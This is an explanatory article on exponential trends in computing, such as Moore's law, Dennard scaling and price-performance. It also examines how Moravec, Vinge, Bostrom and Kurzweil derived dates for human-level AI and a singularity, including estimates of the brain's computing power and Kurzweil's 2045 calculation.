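# Exponential growth in computing and the forecasts of a singularity by mid-century

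## What is growing exponentially, and what is meant by a singularity?

For about a century, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a roughly steady percentage each year. Since the 1970s, forecasters have extended that trend to estimate when computers will match the human brain. Some have also predicted the date of a "singularity", a transformation of society by machine intelligence beyond which, they argue, the future cannot be predicted. The best-known date is 2045, from the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Judging such a date requires clear terms, because several things in computing grow exponentially, at different speeds, and writers have used "singularity" for ideas that have little in common.

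### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time is constant. Something that doubles every two years goes through 20 doublings in 40 years and ends about a million times larger than it began (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). After the first 20 years it is only 1,024 times larger, and half of its final size comes from the last two years.

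On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve stays near the bottom axis and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic chart, on which each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten (an order of magnitude) instead of adding a fixed amount. Every doubling takes up the same height on this chart, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If N = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, then log N = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2, which is a straight line in t. Most of the forecasts begin by extending such a line.

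As the logarithmic chart shows, an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so it has no "knee". The apparent bend on an ordinary chart moves when the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity is Near*, hosted by the Kurzweil Library, nevertheless places the world near the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. A growing quantity can pass a threshold that people care about, such as the computing power of a brain, but a claim about that threshold needs its own evidence.

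### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

The most famous exponential in computing concerns the number of components on a chip, a piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, came to it through manufacturing costs. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to be faulty, and past some point the scrapped chips push the cost per component back up. The number of components that minimized this cost was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components for 1975. He based this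 projection on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*.

Yearly doubling held for the decade. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then analyzed what had caused the growth. Doubling every year since 1959, when the first transistor of the modern flat type was made, implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly giving more of the chip's surface to working components and less to the isolation and wiring between them. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but cleverness could add perhaps only another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s. His figures support this, since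 larger chips and finer lines alone gave a factor of 640 in 16 years, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

People now use "Moore's law" to mean the two-year version. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject adds the condition "with minimal rise in cost", which matters because a chip with twice the transistors at twice the price gives the buyer no more transistors per dollar.

Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of nature. Moore fitted a line to a few years of data and changed its slope when one of the causes of growth weakened. The trend reflects what engineers and companies achieved, and partly what they aimed to achieve. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* recounts that the doubling went from a casual observation to a motive for innovation once Moore had co-founded Intel. Transistor counts have nonetheless grown very large, and in 2024 a company unveiled a chip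 with 4 trillion transistors.

Transistors give off heat, and The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt unless each one used less power. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), a paper from IBM, showed how to reduce that power. Engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by some factor κ, lower its voltage by the same factor, and raise by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how the silicon conducts. The current then falls by κ, and so does the switching delay, which makes the transistor κ times faster. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ². The area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change. Dennard and his colleagues checked the rule on transistors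 that differed by a factor of five, and the two sets of electrical measurements nearly coincided after rescaling, except that the sharpness with which the current dies away as the transistor switches off did not scale. This rule, now known as Dennard scaling, gave chipmakers smaller, faster transistors with no extra heat per unit of area until about 2005.

### Four measures that people confuse

Moore's law describes the number of transistors per chip. The speed of a single processor depends instead on how fast its transistors switch and how designers arrange them. Transistor counts and processor speed rose together only while Dennard scaling lasted, but during that time many people came to treat "computers get twice as fast every two years" as a statement of Moore's law.

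Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, after correction for inflation. Kurzweil and most of his predecessors relied on this measure. Unlike a transistor count, it applies to mechanical calculators and vacuum-tube machines, so a chart of it can start long before the first chip. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, put the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and grows by a factor of roughly 37 billion over the whole period.

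The total computing power in use depends on price-performance and on spending, and spending has recently contributed more to its growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Multiplied by the 1.5-fold yearly gain in price-performance, that gives 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth they report for the computing used in the largest AI training runs. Fourfold yearly growth means a doubling every six months. Measured on a logarithmic scale, more than two thirds of the rise comes from increased spending, so it should not be read as a faster Moore's law. Chips and budgets also face different limits, so a forecast that extends the total trend assumes that both will keep growing.

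### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasts assume that growth will be faster than exponential, which can mean two very different things. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes them by how the speed at which a quantity A grows depends on A. If the speed is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A × log A, which rises only slightly faster than A, growth is double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. If it is proportional to A raised to any power above one, such as A², growth is hyperbolic.

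The table compares three quantities that start at 2 and first double after two years. Time t is in years.

| Growth | Formula | First four doubling times (years) | Value after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A = 2 × 2^(t/2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 64 |
| Double exponential | A = 2^(2^(t/2)) | 2, 1.17, 0.83, 0.64 | about 4.3 billion |
| Hyperbolic | A = 8/(4 − t) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | none: infinite at year 4 |

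Doubling times shrink in both of the lower rows, but only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit within that time. In the double exponential case, the doubling times shrink more slowly and their sum grows without limit, so the quantity becomes enormous but is still finite at any date.

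Kurzweil's theory belongs in the middle row. His "law of accelerating returns" starts from the idea that each generation of technology helps to build the next. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) summarizes the theory as also holding that success draws in more resources, so "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially". Taken literally, a law of that form never produces an infinity. Kurzweil accepts this, writing in *The Singularity is Near* that growth rates will look essentially vertical before the middle of the century but remain mathematically finite.

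### The meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computer science, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's account is one sentence long. It does not mention a date, machine intelligence or the price of computing, or make clear which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If they meant the phrase technically, it described a breakdown of regular behaviour rather than a curve going to infinity.

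Since then the term has gained more meanings, and Sandberg lists nine. In the strict mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which the equation for some quantity gives infinity, as the hyperbolic formula does in year 4. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen in reality, and treats the infinity as a sign that some force missing from the equation must take over before that date. Sandberg complains that critics often assume the technological singularity must be a mathematical one and dismiss it as unphysical, although most of its proponents mean something else.

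Another sense is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave this sense its classic form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He argued that once technology creates minds greater than human ones, people will have to discard their models of the future, because they will be unable to follow the thinking of the beings that drive events. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. Sceptics use the word in the same way. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP blog post by a computer scientist who doubts the whole idea, defines it as a notional moment when change becomes too rapid for anyone to understand its implications. This sense requires neither infinity nor a particular growth curve, but it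 fits poorly with the many detailed accounts of life after the singularity.

*Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes the singularity as a future period, not an instant, in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence, and in which people combine their minds with machine intelligence. Kurzweil forecasts that by the end of the century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. A trillion trillion is about 80 doublings, which would take 160 years at two years each, so the forecast depends heavily on doubling times getting shorter.

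Whether a claim about the singularity is controversial can depend on which sense the speaker has in mind. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described the change as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. He was therefore using the word in a sense close to Kurzweil's, not in the mathematical sense.

### The premises behind a mid-century date

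Every mid-century forecast of a singularity based on computing trends assumes that the price of computing will keep falling on trend, that some known amount of computing is enough for human-level intelligence, that the software to use it will arrive in time, and that society will then be transformed. All four assumptions have to hold. If a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent.

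In his essay, Vinge based his forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. For the amount of computing required, he drew on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in 1992. A minority there believed that the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally supposed, in which case the gap might be ten orders of magnitude.

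The two views differ by a factor of ten million, but steady exponential growth turns that into a difference of only 40 years. If the computing power that a constant budget buys grows 1.5 times a year, it takes 17 years to gain three orders of magnitude and 57 to gain ten, so parity arrives in 2009 on one view and 2049 on the other. Forecasters often find this reassuring, since even a very large error about the brain moves the date by only a few decades, but this holds only while the price trend continues.

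Vinge was cautious about software. He expected many false starts, and thought that machines with minds of their own would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also thought that if engineers could not write software to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

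He argued by analogy for the final step, the transformation of society. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. He expected superhuman minds to outpace humans in a similar way and to build their own successors on ever shorter time scales. He did not think computing power alone would transform society. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

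## How were the first dates read off the falling cost of computing?

Hans Moravec dated human-level machines with a calculation in three steps, and other early forecasters adapted it or borrowed its results. He estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain. He worked out what that much computing cost at the time. Then he extended the falling price until it reached a sum that someone would plausibly pay. Suppose a brain needs C operations per second, a dollar buys P of them today, the budget is B dollars, and price-performance doubles every T years. The wait in years is then

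T × log₂(C / (P × B)).

Only P is documented. Forecasters have to argue for their values of the other three, and even the choice of budget has shifted the forecast dates by decades.

### A million PDP-10s

In the early 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a computer see, but his laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and was far too slow. Moravec (1976) estimated the shortfall in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He reckoned that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million pixels. A PDP-10 would take 160 seconds to do one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons and their switching speed, also gave a factor of about a million.

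The price of a transistor had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected microprocessors to speed this up, cutting the price a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars could already buy a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. In ten years the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million of them, so a million-dollar machine could match a brain by about 1986.

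Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if only speed were missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human vision in slow motion, which nobody could do.

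But Moravec expected fast machines to help people find the right program, so his case did not depend on already having it. Researchers could try out wasteful methods, compare them and improve whatever worked. He compared this to building aeroplanes, arguing that with enough engine power even a shingle will fly, and aerodynamic refinements can come later. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

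### From the retina to the whole brain

Two decades later, Moravec (1998) made a more careful estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina repeats them about ten times a second, which is equivalent to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

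A total of 100 trillion instructions a second, divided among 100 billion neurons, gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, accepted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole.

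Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each position. For chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain's computing power for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is hardly a test, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and one thirtieth is the number that makes the two figures agree.

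Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their brains cost about $1,000. The supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no point in spending that on one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The doubling time of computing power had shrunk from two years after the war to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

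A personal computer of 1997 managed a little over 100 MIPS, a millionth of what Moravec's forecast required. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, which would be complete in 2017 if computing power doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. The forecast therefore depended on the fast pace of the 1980s and 1990s lasting about three more decades.

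### Does AI wait for hardware?

A predicted date for sufficient hardware is also a date for human-level AI only if the software keeps up. Moravec (1998) claimed in *Power and Presence* that it does, and that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. His evidence was the history of AI budgets. Researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

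After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive long distances. Computer chess had improved all along, because manufacturers lent their best machines for the publicity and so spared it the earlier freeze in computing power.

This is a good explanation of why AI disappointed people in the 1970s and 1980s, and the contrast with chess is evidence for it. But chess programs play better when they look further ahead, so faster hardware improves them more directly than it improves most software. Moravec himself credited their rise to a handful of good ideas as well as to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. The claim that weak hardware held AI back is therefore more plausible than the claim that powerful hardware is enough to produce it.

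### How Moravec's date moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed his own forecasts. In the early 1970s he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second, and thought that a project the size of the Apollo moon programme could wire together enough microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he had given up on an Apollo-style project and hoped instead for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

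In the mid-1980s he redid the calculation more carefully, comparing what the retina is known to do with similar steps in computer vision. He scaled the result up by the number of neurons, got 10¹³, and predicted that much power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure to 10¹⁴. He also cut the price of the machine to $1,000. Together the two changes required a hundred times more computing power per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030 because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before.

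Moravec's last forecast put the date about 45 years later than his first. His estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold, which accounts for ten of those years at his original rate of a tenfold price fall every five years. His assumed budget shrank from a few billion dollars to $1,000, more than six orders of magnitude, which accounts for over 30. Most of the delay therefore came from his changing view of what anyone would pay, and little of it from neuroscience.

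The $1,000 condition is also the oddest of his assumptions. In a blog post for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) pointed out that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. She expected someone to build one at that price, a little over a decade before the price fell to $1,000. At $1,000, a computer used 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, far less than the value of its work.

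### Vinge and Bostrom

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has the same basis. He cited Moravec for both the hardware trend and the estimate of when machines would match the brain's raw power, and did no price calculation himself. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and the deadline of a "within thirty years" forecast moves each time someone repeats it. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would have set back most of these routes.

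The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) outlined a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the 21st century. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10¹⁷.

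He based his dates on the fastest supercomputer in the world, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, rather than on a cheap personal computer. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the fastest machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to one.

Bostrom based his estimate for software on neuroscience. Experimenters had rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, which then became sensitive to visual features. He took this and similar findings to mean that the cortex is a general learner with little built in, and that programmers would therefore need only its learning rules and rough initial layout. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know these well enough by about 2012. After that, faster chips alone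 would be enough for machines to surpass people, since a human-level program thinks twice as fast on a computer that is twice as fast.

He thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, but the dates he derived from his upper bound all fall after that.

Bostrom noted in later postscripts that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005. This exceeded Moravec's figure and fell within the years Bostrom had given, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability below 50 percent. Grace calculated that by 2015 the computing power Moravec had equated with a human brain cost about $3 an hour to run. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more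 than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

The hardware became available when Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not. Either his estimate of 10¹⁴ was too low, or progress in software does not follow progress in hardware as closely as he thought.

### How much computing does a brain need?

Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of dates in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An emulation is a software copy of a particular brain, and its cost depends on how much biological detail it has to include. The table gives the first year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power. The fast trend is a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, as in supercomputers, and the slow trend is a tenfold gain every 6.4 years, as in ordinary computers.

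| Detail simulated | Operations per second | Year on fast trend | Year on slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical processes of metabolism inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

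A billion-dollar project could start 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap found the three middle levels the most plausible. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) later used simulations that also covered funding, brain scanning and neuroscience. It found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if emulation is feasible.

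Copying a brain may take far more computing than matching its abilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much matching them would take in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Bostrom used a rate of 100 signals a second, which is at least a hundred times Carlsmith's and which Carlsmith strongly doubts.

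Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures are within Carlsmith's range. Published estimates as a whole vary much more widely. AI Impacts lists figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸, though it doubts that all of them are credible. The highest is based on the assumption that the brain computes with the protein filaments inside its cells, which switch every nanosecond.

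Carlsmith also reworked the retina calculation. Moravec had not counted some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to changes in light, and suppressing vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals of the retina's output cells. Such a network for the whole retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from retina to brain is just as uncertain, from as little as 1,000 by number of neurons to up to a million by number of synapses. Depending on these choices, the retina method gives anything from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats the high results as weak evidence, because the networks may use far more computing than the retina's functions require.

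Counting parts can also go wrong, as he illustrates with the V100, a chip popular for AI work. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, 200,000 times fewer. An estimate based on synapses could be too high for the same reason, if a well-written program could skip much of their internal machinery.

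All these figures are for running a finished mind, and creating one takes more computation. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used brain estimates to work out how much computation training would take. Moravec had seen part of the problem. He suggested that factories might train robot minds on supercomputers with a thousand times the power of the robot's own computer, but his date was for the robot's computer.

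### What an error costs in years

The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap allows about five years for each extra order of magnitude and concludes that exact numbers are not necessary. Bostrom allowed three to five years. An order of magnitude is log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings, so each one adds a delay of about 3.32 times the doubling time. The table applies this calculation to the disagreements above.

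| Size of the disagreement | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Three orders (Moravec's figure against Bostrom's upper bound) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Four orders (Carlsmith's range) | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Seven orders (the roadmap's three middle levels) | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| Sixteen orders (all published estimates) | 53 | 106 | 159 |

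If computing power doubles every year, as it did in the late 1990s, even a thousandfold error moves the forecast date by only a decade, so the forecasters' calm is reasonable. If doubling takes three years, the same error moves the date by about 30 years.

An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power, because it affects every remaining doubling. Moravec's personal computer of 1997 needed 20 more doublings to match the brain. With the same estimate for the brain, it would get there in 2017 if each doubling took one year, in 2037 if it took two, and in 2057 if it took three. Grace reports that by 2009 Moravec believed cost reductions had slowed since 1990, and expected the gap to take another 20 or 30 years to close. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown, and found that 2015 prices were in line with his original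 curve.

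## How does Kurzweil get from price charts to 2045?

Like Moravec, Ray Kurzweil started from a chart of computing prices, an estimate of the brain's computing power and a budget. But his date of 2045 also depends on his argument that doubling times keep getting shorter, and on his choice to date an event far beyond the point at which a machine matches one brain.

### The law of accelerating returns

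In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil presented his law as a general feature of evolution, in which the time between important events gets shorter as order builds up. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), his article for Scientific American, attributes this to an evolutionary process building on its past achievements, including improvements in its own means of evolving. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to the first cells, stone tools and the microchip.

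*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that continued growth depends on new methods as well as on the feedback from better tools and growing investment. Any one method eventually exhausts its potential, but Kurzweil expects another to replace it and keep the overall trend going.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the 21st century would therefore produce about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The total is that high only if each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Nobody can check either figure, because a "year of progress" has no unit of measurement.

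Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers spanning the 20th century. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic chart because the doubling time shrank. Computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

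Kurzweil's account of Moore's law would explain the yearly doubling. Every 24 months, he wrote, chipmakers put twice as many transistors on a chip, and the circuits also run twice as fast because electrons have less far to travel. That quadruples computing power in two years. Under Dennard scaling, however, twice as many transistors in the same area run only 1.41 times faster, so computing power grows 2.8-fold in two years and doubles every 16 months. Even that gain in speed ended around 2005, the year he published *The Singularity is Near*.

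He also charted memory, DNA sequencing, internet hosts and other technologies. *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that he seems to have cherry-picked them and does not mention the many technologies that broke his law. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil told the writer Kevin Kelly that his chart of milestones in evolution cannot validly be extended because both its axes are logarithmic. He said a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and technologies are available to continue the trend. By that rule, he cannot get a date from the history of life, so the case for 2045 has to come from the price data.

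### The equations and the fitted curve

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the feedback into equations. V is the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially: W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Computing speed also grows exponentially.

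Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and lets them grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, which rises with N. The solution has an exponential inside an exponential, W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], which is double exponential growth.

All of these relationships are assumptions. Kurzweil does not measure W, and it has no obvious unit. He calls V = c₁W conservative because the effects of independent innovations multiply rather than add. The riskier assumption is that doubling computer speed doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced, however much people already know. If that rate grew only with the square root of computer speed, W would eventually grow like t² instead of exponentially. He also derives a double exponential another way, by assuming that knowledge benefits from a network effect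 proportional to W × log W. He rejects stronger feedback that would make knowledge infinite, since matter and energy appear to be finite.

The dates come from a separate formula, which Kurzweil fitted to the 20th-century machines. If S is the number of operations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00].

The table shows what the formula gives.

| Year | Operations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
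|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that yearly doubling had already begun, but the fitted curve does not reach that rate until about 2015. For 2000 onwards, he also assumed that computers would mostly do simple neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption brings the dates forward by about six years.

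The equations also match the fitted curve poorly. In the model, the growth rate of computing speed is proportional to N, the resources for computing. On the curve, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2 percent a year, so the two agree only if N grew by 1.2 percent a year. Yet Kurzweil expected spending on computing to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or nearly 10 percent a year. In his model, a tenfold rise in N would cut a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. The equations show how feedback could produce a double exponential, but they do not explain the particular one he used.

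### The calculation of 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by taking programs that reproduce what a single region does and scaling them up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina gave 10¹⁴ operations per second. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needed 10¹¹, which scales up to about 10¹⁴ because the regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. Scaling up a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, gave 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious, and estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these regions handle the senses or movement and he had no comparable program for a region responsible for reasoning.

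With ten billion people, 10¹⁶ operations per second each makes 10²⁶ for all human brains together. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Operations per second added per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
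| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each figure in the third row is a billion times the one in the first. Kurzweil thought a billionfold expansion of intelligence would count as a singularity, and set the date at 2045. He did not think parity in the early 2030s would expand intelligence enough.

The two columns imply that the computing power $1,000 buys grows from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ operations per second in about 13 years, which requires 30 doublings, or one roughly every five months. Kurzweil thought that specialized chips and idle computers on the internet might raise the earlier figure to 10²⁰, but that would still leave 20 doublings of about eight months each. His fitted curve, however, reaches only a fortieth of the required 10²⁶ in 2045, so the appendix gives 2049 as the year in which $1,000 matches the human race.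 In Scientific American he put that milestone at 2055, using a brain estimate twice as high. These differences are small for a forecast made decades ahead, but they show that the price chart does not single out 2045.

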